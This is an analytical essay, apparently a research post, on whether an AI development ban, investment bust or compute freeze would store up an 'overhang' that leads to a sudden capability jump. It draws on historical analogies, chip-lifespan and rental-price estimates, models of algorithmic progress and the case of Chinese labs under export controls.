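
Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative. The first is that temporary bans rarely end completely, because rules are easier to pass than to repeal. When a temporary ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry that opposes it probably has less money and influence than before. He cites research on close state referendums, which finds that about 40 per cent of the policies they decided were still in force a century later.

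When a ban ends, some restrictions tend to remain. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences announced a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the ban with guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set conditions for others. Regulators have since relaxed some guidelines, but the rules are still stricter than before the ban.

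This explanation makes a sudden and complete release less likely, but it has no bearing on what would happen after one. If complete releases are rare, that is one reason history contains so little evidence about them.

His second explanation is that a ban dispels hype. Young technologies often lose money and depend on investors who believe in future profits, and even a temporary ban gives those investors a reason to put their money elsewhere. Venture capital can return quickly once a ban is lifted, but skilled people return more slowly, because students will have chosen other fields and experienced staff will have changed careers. The argument is weaker for an AI company that can support itself by selling the models it already has.

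*Against “argument from overhang risk”* also raises the third explanation, weaker demand for the input, as an objection. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most developers use, and the only market for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Cars built for the land speed record made up practically none of the market for jet engines, so a pause in record attempts had little effect on demand for them. The land speed record, the one partial success, is therefore a poor guide to AI, except in a pause where companies keep buying chips for inference.

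Heninger concludes that if a ban on AI development ever ended, progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to jump. He still thinks an overhang is plausible and bad enough to take into account.

### Whether AI depends more on its input

The main objection, from a reader's comment at AI Impacts, is that progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so a pause stores up very little overhang. AI progress may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if frontier AI is paused.

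Heninger's own cases give this objection some support. Cable engineers and accelerator physicists needed better designs. Drivers chasing the land speed record depended heavily on a powerful engine that other people developed for other customers, and that record is the only one that jumped after an outside interruption. This is only one case, so the support is weak.

Chess programs also gained from cheaper computing. AI Impacts found that the rating of the best program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. But chess programmers could use each new computer as it arrived, so no unused hardware accumulated, and their steady progress doesn't show whether an overhang would have caused a jump.

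How much AI progress developers could recover with chips alone remains in dispute. Heninger's doubt about chip demand concerns how many chips would accumulate during a ban, and the reader's objection concerns how useful they would be. Both could be right, in which case a ban would store fewer chips than the old trend suggests, but each chip would still be very useful.

### Gaming chips and digital text

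AI itself may offer a better example. Modern AI models are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights, and people were producing the chips and text needed to train them long before anyone trained models like ChatGPT. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* lists what was in place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production from other chips to GPUs and adapt the designs to neural networks. A huge amount of text was already digital.

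These inputs first produced large gains in image recognition. In 2010 the best entry in ImageNet, an annual competition for programs that label pictures, mislabelled 28.2 per cent of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. In 2011 every team still got at least a quarter wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on two gaming GPUs, cut the error to 16.4 per cent, while every competitor remained above 25 per cent.

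AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years of progress, but it was still a smaller jump. The best score improved by at most 3.2 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and AlexNet then improved it by at least 8.6 in a single year. At the earlier rate, that is at least 2.7 years of progress, although that rate is based on only two competitions.

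It is less clear that the chips came before the method. AI Impacts traces image recognition with neural networks back to LeNet, which appears to date from 1998. The newer ingredients were powerful gaming chips and the ImageNet pictures, which researchers had released in 2009. As with the fourth generation of optical cables, several pieces had to be ready at once. Gamers were paying for the chips, so slow progress in AI didn't hold back their development. It would now, because AI companies are among the chipmakers' biggest customers.

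ChatGPT's release looked like a much bigger jump because many more people began using capabilities that had hardly changed. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reports that it reached 100 million users in two months by some estimates. In the magazine's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Liam Fedus of OpenAI explains that his team built it from the same language model as InstructGPT, an earlier system, with some conversational data added. His colleague John Schulman says that the two did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks and that ChatGPT was simply easier to use.

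Investment jumped next. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. The seven-month doubling time in the same survey would give only about 170-fold growth by May 2026, so the larger figure may be too high. In either case, chipmakers could expand that fast only because they already had factories and designs to adapt.

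Investors' money kept up the growth in training compute that was already under way. Developers took more than a decade to draw on capacity that the games industry had built up. Apart from AlexNet's result, the evidence points to a long period of fast growth rather than a sudden leap in capability. Developers didn't know in 2012 how far neural networks would improve with scale, and investors paid for each larger model after seeing what the last one could do. When a ban on further scaling ended, developers would already know that scaling had worked up to the legal limit, and they would own chips made for AI. They could therefore move much faster than the developers of the 2010s.

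## An investment bust: how much idle chips add

Investors paid for the growth in computing power after ChatGPT, and they could stop. Harris Kupperman, an investor quoted in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, estimated in August 2025 that AI companies would need revenues of $160 billion a year for at least a decade to break even on that year's spending. He later doubled the figure because AI data centres go out of date so quickly. Disappointing sales could set off a bust, or a data shortage could do so by making larger models look pointless.

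### What a collapse in funding leaves behind

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). If investors refused to give the two labs more money, the labs would let leases lapse, and the cloud companies would still have the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies have other income and could afford to wait. Smaller cloud companies that borrowed to buy chips would still have to pay their lenders, so they would rent out the chips for whatever they could get. Existing models would stay in service as long as customers paid more than it costs to run them.

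Unused compute has already changed hands this way, though in a boom. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI could not use its Colossus 1 data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic then agreed to rent the whole site, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. In a bust, the next tenant would pay much less and still get a building with power, without waiting for a new one.

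### How fast chips age

Chips fail under load. Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 implied a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year in heavily used clusters. An unnamed specialist at Google's parent company reportedly gives a heavily used GPU one to two years, or three at most, but Tom's Hardware could not verify the person's identity. Both figures are for chips that work most of the day, so chips that stand switched off should fail less often.

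Idle chips also go out of date. Nvidia's Blackwell generation is four to five times as fast as the H100 at inference, according to *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). A data centre with limited power earns more by giving that power to the new chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) concludes that at some point an old chip costs more to run than it earns. This argument is weaker in a deep bust, because the old chips aren't replaced if nobody buys new ones.

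Epoch AI measured how long developers kept using a chip design for models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. For the five designs it counted from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Developers stopped using these designs for such models while better chips were arriving, so a design might stay in use longer in a bust.

Company accounts assume a longer life. The three largest cloud companies had settled on six years by 2023, before the wave of AI spending, according to SiliconANGLE. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025), while the research firm Alpine Macro calls such fears overstated. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has wondered aloud whether advanced chips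 last three years, four, five or longer. In the same article, *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), Microsoft's Satya Nadella says his company spaces out its spending so that its chips don't all become obsolete at once. That helps less when the stock triples every year, because two thirds of the chips are then less than a year old.

Rents have not settled the argument. By December 2025 the hourly rent of an H100 had fallen from more than $8 to about $2.10, and Princeton CITP took this as evidence that buyers of old chips could not absorb the supply. Buyers need power, cooling, networking and expertise, and the companies that have these are mostly trying to sell chips themselves. Demand then recovered, and by October 2026 H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January. Every chip in the data behind Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* rented for 9 to 143 per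 cent more than a steady six-year decline would imply. Rents depend on customer demand, so they are weak evidence of how long a chip will physically last. The December 2025 rents are the better guide to a bust.

Other inputs shrink too. Chipmakers would cancel expansions, and Epoch AI estimates that a major factory upgrade takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months to get the equipment. Some researchers would leave the field, and those who stayed would have less money for work on algorithms and less compute for the experiments it requires.

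### A bound on the gain

Suppose the largest training run before the bust used R chips, and S chips still work when the money returns. A developer that got hold of all of them could train for the same length of time with at most S/R times the compute:

largest gain in training compute = S ÷ R

Idle chips can multiply the compute of a training run by at most one divided by the share of the chip stock that the earlier run used. If that run used 2 per cent of the stock, the gain cannot exceed a factor of 50. Training for six months instead of three would double the gain, but a developer can do that without a bust. The gain from idle chips also comes only once, because after a run on the whole stock any further growth needs new chips or longer runs.

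Published estimates allow a worked example, with a bust that begins at the end of 2025:

- About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, by Epoch AI's estimate. The unit rates each chip by its peak number of 8-bit operations relative to an H100.
- The largest run used 250,000 H100s for three months. This follows Josh You of Epoch AI, who told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 operations would tie up about half of OpenAI's 500,000 or so GPUs for that long.
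- The stock had tripled every year, as it did in 2025, and nobody buys another chip.
- Every chip retires after four years, and 9 per cent of the rest fail each year.

At the start, S/R is 16 million divided by 250,000, or 64. The table shows how the bound shrinks for the whole world's chips and for one developer with 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

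| Years without new chips | Share of chips still working | Largest gain, whole world's chips | Largest gain, one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 64 times | 6.8 times |
| 1 | 88% | 56 times | 6.0 times |
| 2 | 74% | 47 times | 5.0 times |
| 3 | 50% | 32 times | 3.4 times |
| 4 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last column is more useful because nobody could realistically commandeer every AI chip in the world. After a one-year bust, the developer could just about return to the old trend of fivefold growth a year. After a three-year bust, the old trend would have multiplied training compute by 125, but the developer could increase it only 3.4-fold, about nine months of the old growth.

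Even those gains are on the high side. By one estimate, OpenAI used 44 per cent of its compute for inference. If its customers stayed through the bust and kept using that share, the gain at the start would be 3.8 instead of 6.8. Location also limits the gain, because training across distant data centres is less efficient. xAI's two Colossus sites together held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only 2.2 times as many as the earlier run used. Developers also rarely mix chip types in training. Epoch AI's data on frontier models includes only four trained on more than one chip design.

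The assumption that chips last four years matters most for long busts. If they lasted six years, as cloud companies assume in their accounts, 61 per cent would still work after four years, and the bound for all the world's chips would be 39 instead of zero. With the unnamed Google specialist's three-year maximum, no chips would be left after three years.

A complete stop in purchases is an extreme case. Customers bought roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and on the assumptions above a stock of 20 million, which is everything sold up to then, would lose about 2.5 million in the first year. Purchases would have to fall by more than four fifths before the stock began to shrink. If they halved, the stock would still be about a fifth larger a year later. Epoch AI similarly argues that the stock could keep growing for years if spending stayed flat. So in a mild bust the chips keep accumulating,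 and how many are idle depends on how far demand from customers falls.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips threefold, a later bust would leave a smaller potential overhang. The bound falls from 64 to 38 in one year because each run uses a larger share of the existing chips.

### Why fibre kept its value longer

The telecom crash of 2001 is a common comparison. In the late 1990s almost everyone in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing at least tenfold a year, and companies raced to lay optical cable for it. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, saw at the time that traffic was doubling only once a year. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90 per cent or more of their peak value, according to Transformer.

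At Odlyzko's growth rates, if companies had built exactly what the forecast called for, 80 per cent of the new capacity would have been unused after one year and 96 per cent after two. If they had then stopped building, traffic would have needed almost five more years to fill it. Companies did not follow the forecast exactly. But a wait of several years was affordable, because much of the cost of a cable is in digging and in the ducts, which last for decades, and upgrading the fibre inside them is relatively cheap. Anyone who took over a bankrupt company's network got one that would still be useful when traffic caught up.

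AI data centres may have a useful life of only three to five years. Fibre owners lost little capacity by waiting five years, but the same wait would leave nothing of the chip stock in the table. Chips are also an expensive part of a data centre, whereas fibre is cheap to replace once the duct is there.

Chips also cost more to keep running. Odlyzko points out that Britain left hardly any of its railway lines unused after the crash of the 1840s, because they earned enough to cover their running expenses. An old GPU may not do so when electricity is expensive and newer chips are available. GPUs also have few uses outside AI. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School describes a GPU data centre as bad at storage, backup and most general computing. This would make a price collapse worse for the owners, but few other industries would compete with AI developers for the chips.

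A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter expects the bursting of an AI bubble to slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because so much of AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute. The ageing of chips supports that view, since internet companies could grow for years by using cable already in the ground, which ages more slowly.

### How fast the money comes back

Epoch AI expects investors to prefer paying for compute in tenfold steps, and after a bust they would also have recent losses in mind. Even during the 2024 boom, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure.

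The idle chips can be used quickly because they already have buildings and power. But by the table's figures, they could raise a single developer's training compute only 3 to 7 times, less than one tenfold step. Chipmakers and builders have to expand again to supply the rest of that step and the one after it. If investors watch sales for a year before they commit, and the new chips and buildings then take two years, training compute grows tenfold in three years. That is about 2.2-fold a year, less than half the old rate. A bust could thus end with one modest jump followed by slower growth than before.

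Money has sometimes moved much faster than that. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, because chip factories could switch from other products. Factories that lost AI orders in a bust could later switch back to AI chips, up to their existing capacity. Epoch AI also lists ways to shorten the wait: better tests might show what a model is worth before its release, and builders can apply for permits before they have the money. A government that wanted strong AI badly enough could pay for everything up front.

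Still, Epoch AI expects longer lead times to slow the build-out even without a bust. On current trends OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the delays would push that to about 2035.

Some companies might never stop scaling. Google and Meta could pay for AI with profits from their other businesses, and at Meta the decision formally rests with Mark Zuckerberg. If only the companies that depend on outside investment stopped, the largest training runs would keep growing, though perhaps more slowly, and the industry might hardly stall.

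### Cheap chips for more developers

Some people worry less about one giant run than about who else could train a strong model. Transformer suggests that wealthy investors or AI companies could buy compute at a small fraction of its original price after a crash and accelerate their own research. The bound also applies to this case, because a stock of chips that could support one run 64 times as large as the last could instead support 64 runs of the old size at once, by 64 different developers.

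The cost of such a run would fall, but perhaps not by much. Using 250,000 H100s for three months takes about 550 million chip-hours, which would cost $1.15 billion at the December 2025 rent of $2.10 per chip-hour. Princeton CITP thought that rents at that level covered little more than running costs. If so, owners would switch chips off rather than rent them for much less, and a frontier-sized run would still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Buying the chips at a steep discount would not reduce the electricity they use.

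The most likely buyers are also large companies, because they have the buildings, power and staff. Five of them already own most of the chips. Cheap compute would help smaller developers more with runs well below the frontier, which need a few thousand chips that they can rent for some weeks. So a bust might produce more models near the old frontier without moving it much, and regulators would have more developers to watch.

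### Scarce or in surplus in late 2026

AI compute was scarce for most of 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of GPUs had risen about 30 per cent during the year, and by October rents for Nvidia's H200 had risen 160 per cent since January. The market turned, at least in part, in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply", meaning unsold servers. Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that 59 per cent of participants at one trading event for GPU contracts wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy.

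Part of the surplus comes from a US rule that took effect on 19 November. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* explains that the rule requires licences for certain data centres abroad that rent substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Operators in Asia began to look for customers elsewhere. The index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* shows that the rent of a B300, one of the Blackwell chips, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, still 58 per cent higher than a year before. In China, chips are scarcer than ever. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300s worth about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million there in October.

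Other causes look more like the early stage of a bust. A Chinese news report, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), also attributes the fall in chip rents to higher financing costs and delays in building data centres, and warns that lower rents could lead cloud companies to order fewer chips. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some AI startups committed to more servers than they turned out to need.

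In *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Sen relays a report that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters by 20 to 35 per cent, and that Anthropic will not renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. Neither company has confirmed this, and Musk had said the week before that Anthropic would probably keep renting and might want far more. The price cut brought small customers closer to the bulk rates Anthropic and Google already had.

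GPU rents are not all moving in the same direction. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that implied rents rose for the B200, H100 and H200 in the week to 28 November and fell for the B300. Musk said the same day that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). He rents out such clusters, so he has reason to talk up their price. But if he is right, the surplus is mostly in small lots, which a frontier developer could not simply combine for one large training run.

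## Compute stops growing: whether unused algorithms pile up

A compute freeze usually doesn't leave spare chips behind, as a bust can, because developers already use the chips they have and a legal cap or a shortage of chips or electricity keeps them from getting more. A jump when the freeze ends would therefore have to come from algorithms. Researchers keep finding better methods during the freeze, so each chip added afterward contributes more.

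While compute is flat, developers put any new method that works on their existing chips into their next model, so it adds nothing new when compute starts growing again. Only methods that need a larger training run than anyone can carry out can pile up unused.

A compute freeze also takes time to limit the largest training runs, because developers can at first enlarge them by moving chips from other work. That leaves fewer chips to move by the end of the freeze, and fewer experiments that could find new methods.

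### Algorithms that depend on compute

The model that Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025 gives researchers little to store. It has two equations. The first makes a model's *time horizon* depend on effective compute. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems:

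Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. The second equation describes how the algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ determines how much faster they find new methods when E increases, and β determines how quickly new methods get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The equation does not include research staff.

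If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training compute also grows in step with E, the growth rate of the time horizon is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

The fixed multiple requires F to be a power law, which means that a given percentage rise in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from the steady exponential growth of both time horizons and OpenAI's research compute up to 2025. They then checked it on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained with the same methods. After giving each combination of family and benchmark its own baseline, they found that a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the remaining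 variation in time horizon across 30 data points (R² = 0.906). R² rose to 0.949 when they corrected for models whose training data had not grown with their size. The trend still bends down a little for the largest models.

This check supports the first equation by showing that time horizons rise steadily with compute when the methods stay the same. It can't show whether researchers stop finding new methods when compute stops growing, as the second equation implies, and that is the question that matters for a freeze. The historical record doesn't help much either, because compute, staff and spending all grew together.

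The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which slows down after about 2028. AI systems then reach one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the old trend would suggest. The forecast excludes by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software fast enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute. In the second equation, no amount of labour, human or artificial, can make up for missing experiments.

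### A three-year freeze

With no growth in compute, the proportional rule predicts no progress at all. But the rule only holds once algorithms have settled into their new pace, and in a freeze they are still slowing down. The second equation can be solved directly for this case. With E constant, and A set to 1 at the start,

A^β = 1 + β × g × t

where t is the number of years and g is the growth rate at the start. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g the natural logarithm of 3.5, or 1.25. They also estimate that the time horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.454, so doubling effective compute lengthens it by 37 per cent. The last column of the table uses that figure for the three freeze rows. The bottom row instead continues the measured trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months.

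| | Algorithms after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time horizon after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, β = 0.5 | 2.6 times | 5.1 times | 8.3 times | 2.6 times |
| Freeze, β = 1 | 2.3 times | 3.5 times | 4.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Freeze, β = 2 | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |
| No freeze | 3.5 times | 12 times | 43 times | 35 times |

With β = 1, researchers add the same absolute amount of efficiency every year, which is a shrinking percentage of what they already have. By the end of the third year, algorithms are improving only about 1.3-fold a year.

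The row for β = 2 is probably too pessimistic. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If doubling research effort at most doubles the pace of discovery, λ is no greater than 1, so β is no greater than about 1.05. The starting rate is more uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. With β = 1, those extremes give three-year gains of 3-fold and 12-fold.

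Even if all of these methods lay unused until the release, their combined effect would be small. Before the freeze, training compute grew about fivefold a year and algorithms improved 3.5-fold, so effective compute grew 17.5-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of 4.8 is about six and a half months of progress.

Suppose compute starts growing again at its old rate after a three-year freeze, and β is 1. The equation then gives algorithmic improvements of about 1.5-fold in the first year, 2.2-fold in the second and 2.9-fold in the third, compared with 3.5-fold per year before the freeze. Researchers have already found the methods within reach at the frozen level of compute, so they need much more compute before discovery speeds up again. In this model, algorithms never catch up with the old trend and end up three years behind it in the long run.

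### Whether researchers can replace compute

People could make up for some of the missing compute by designing experiments more carefully, running smaller ones and stopping unpromising ones sooner. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues try a version in which staff account for about two thirds of the research effort and experimental compute for one third. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then slows time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is larger when compute stops growing entirely. On the same assumptions, and with β = 1, algorithms would improve about 7.1-fold in three years rather than 4.8-fold.

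AI models can do research too. A more efficient model needs less compute to run, so the same chips can run more copies of it, and the extra copies can look for further efficiencies.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that whether this loop could sustain itself depends on how easily labour replaces compute. They measure this by how much companies change their mix of the two when the relative price changes. If the resulting elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips as long as λ is greater than β. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually holds research back no matter how many AI researchers a laboratory has. Progress could then accelerate only if new ideas became easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

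The estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor use 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Counting raw compute gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. Counting the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and makes them complements. The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of one experiment near their size rose faster than wages.

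Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. They point out that this practically assumes a constant number of frontier-sized experiments, which especially weakens the second estimate.

The difference matters a lot in a freeze. In the extreme case, AI researchers do all the research, more of them can fully replace extra experiments, and progress starts at 3.5-fold a year with β = 1. If λ/β is 0.95, algorithms then improve 31-fold during a three-year freeze, not far below the 43-fold of the old trend. If λ/β is 1.07, they improve 78-fold, and progress is still speeding up at the end.

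The second ratio comes from Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli holds both human staff and chips constant, so the paper in effect models a compute freeze. Progress can sustain itself only if two things improve fast enough. One is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, because otherwise the tasks left to people slow down the rest. The other is the amount of work AI gets out of each chip, because otherwise developers spread the same compute more thinly over more tasks. The share of tasks seems to be growing fast enough, and the work per chip is close to the threshold.

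In 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw each uncertain quantity at random, progress accelerates on its own. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training, so 49 per cent is probably too high for a real freeze in compute.

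Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a more cautious result. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. The researchers think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent a point. They add that the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

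OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total compute stopped growing, compute for AI researchers would have to come out of experiments, training or service to customers.

Neither side's view implies a large overhang. If research depends on compute, few new methods are found during a freeze. If AI researchers can replace compute, many are found, but developers use them as they appear, so capability never stalls much.

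### Methods that pay off only at scale

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 methods that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open model. Half of the methods would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips, or more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost no training compute, in several cases because they are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers didn't have to check whether the model still learned as well.

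Excluding those nine, the compute used to develop a new method is rising about 2.5-fold a year. But if the trend continues to 2028, the median method will still need only about 1,000 H100s, 10 to 100 times fewer than the largest training runs of 2025 used. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That seems too confident for a freeze, because the estimates leave out failed experiments and most later testing at scale. They also cover only pretraining methods that developers of open models disclosed.

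A count of algorithmic methods ignores differences in their value. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* account for only a 7.9-fold gain in small models. Adding published estimates for methods outside those experiments brings the total to less than 100-fold.

They attribute most of the difference to methods whose advantage grows with compute, above all the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. A modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older design it replaced at a modest level of performance, and 29 times at a higher one. At 2017 compute levels, it was about 77 times as efficient. Extrapolating to 2023, they find that the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data explain 88 per cent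 of the gains they can account for, measured in orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters (adjustable weights).

The Transformer also shows how Barnett's result can be compatible with this one, since a method can take little compute to invent but a lot to show how well it works. The Transformer's inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight GPUs, but much of its value appeared only in later, larger runs.

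That kind of method could pile up in a freeze, but researchers might also overlook it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several methods in small models of two sizes. The methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. The methods that depend on scale made the smaller model worse and left the larger one only about as good as before. A laboratory that could not afford larger models might have dropped the scale-dependent methods.

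If compute froze at today's level, developers would miss far less of what new algorithms can do than this comparison suggests. They could still do runs as large as today's biggest, so they would miss only the benefits that begin beyond that size. They could also compare how fast two methods improve as models grow and extrapolate, as in the Transformer experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods for large scales because they knew compute was growing. If it stopped growing, more researchers would presumably look for methods that help on the chips they have. Those methods would raise capability during the freeze, so the jump would be smaller when compute started growing again.

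The same paper sets out an extreme case that is useful as an upper limit:

effective compute = T × min(A, T)

T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Here, better algorithms help only until A reaches the level of T, and further gains have no effect until T grows. Suppose A and T are both 1 when compute freezes, and researchers make algorithms 4.8 times as efficient during the freeze. Effective compute stays at 1 until the freeze ends. If training compute then rises fivefold, effective compute rises 24-fold, compared with fivefold if researchers had found nothing. The stored methods do multiply the new compute, as the overhang argument claims. But a 24-fold rise is only 1.1 years of progress at the old rate, so if the fivefold rise in training compute takes a year, hardly anyone would notice a jump.

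### Laboratories under export controls

Chinese laboratories are the closest current example of stalled compute, because US export controls restrict their access to advanced chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the ban on these chips, not money, has been the company's problem. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a less capable version of the H100. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s for a Llama model that performed no better. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that algorithms can still advance under hardware controls, but they acknowledge that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures and that other differences between the models affect the comparison.

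ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that scarcity does not make laboratories more inventive. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and the leading American ones have about 16 times as much as the Chinese. These American laboratories probably also have the best researchers. Chinese laboratories have found some important efficiencies, but American developers can use those too.

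By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average. One estimate adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would expect an American lead of about 13 months based on compute alone, but estimates that Chinese laboratories close roughly half of that gap through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories got no help from American progress.

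Whitfill and colleagues' equations can be used to estimate roughly how far behind an isolated laboratory would be if it had always had one sixteenth of the leaders' compute and the same number of staff. If experiments are the only input to research, its algorithms would be one fourteenth as efficient as the leaders', which is a lag of about 23 months at the old rate of progress. If staff account for two thirds of the research effort, the lag shrinks to about 15 months. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate but not independent confirmation of it, because both calculations start from the same 16-fold difference in compute.

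Chinese laboratories are a poor guide to a worldwide compute freeze, because they can follow others whose compute is still growing, which no one could do if the freeze were worldwide. They learn from published research, buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months after American companies do, and train on the outputs of American models. Their own compute isn't frozen either, since they rent chips abroad and some get smuggled in.

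A better test may be coming, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning of their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If Chinese models fall further behind as a result, that would suggest that their algorithms depended heavily on work done with other people's compute. Keeping pace would strengthen the case that progress is possible on limited compute, although distillers may find ways around the new safeguards.

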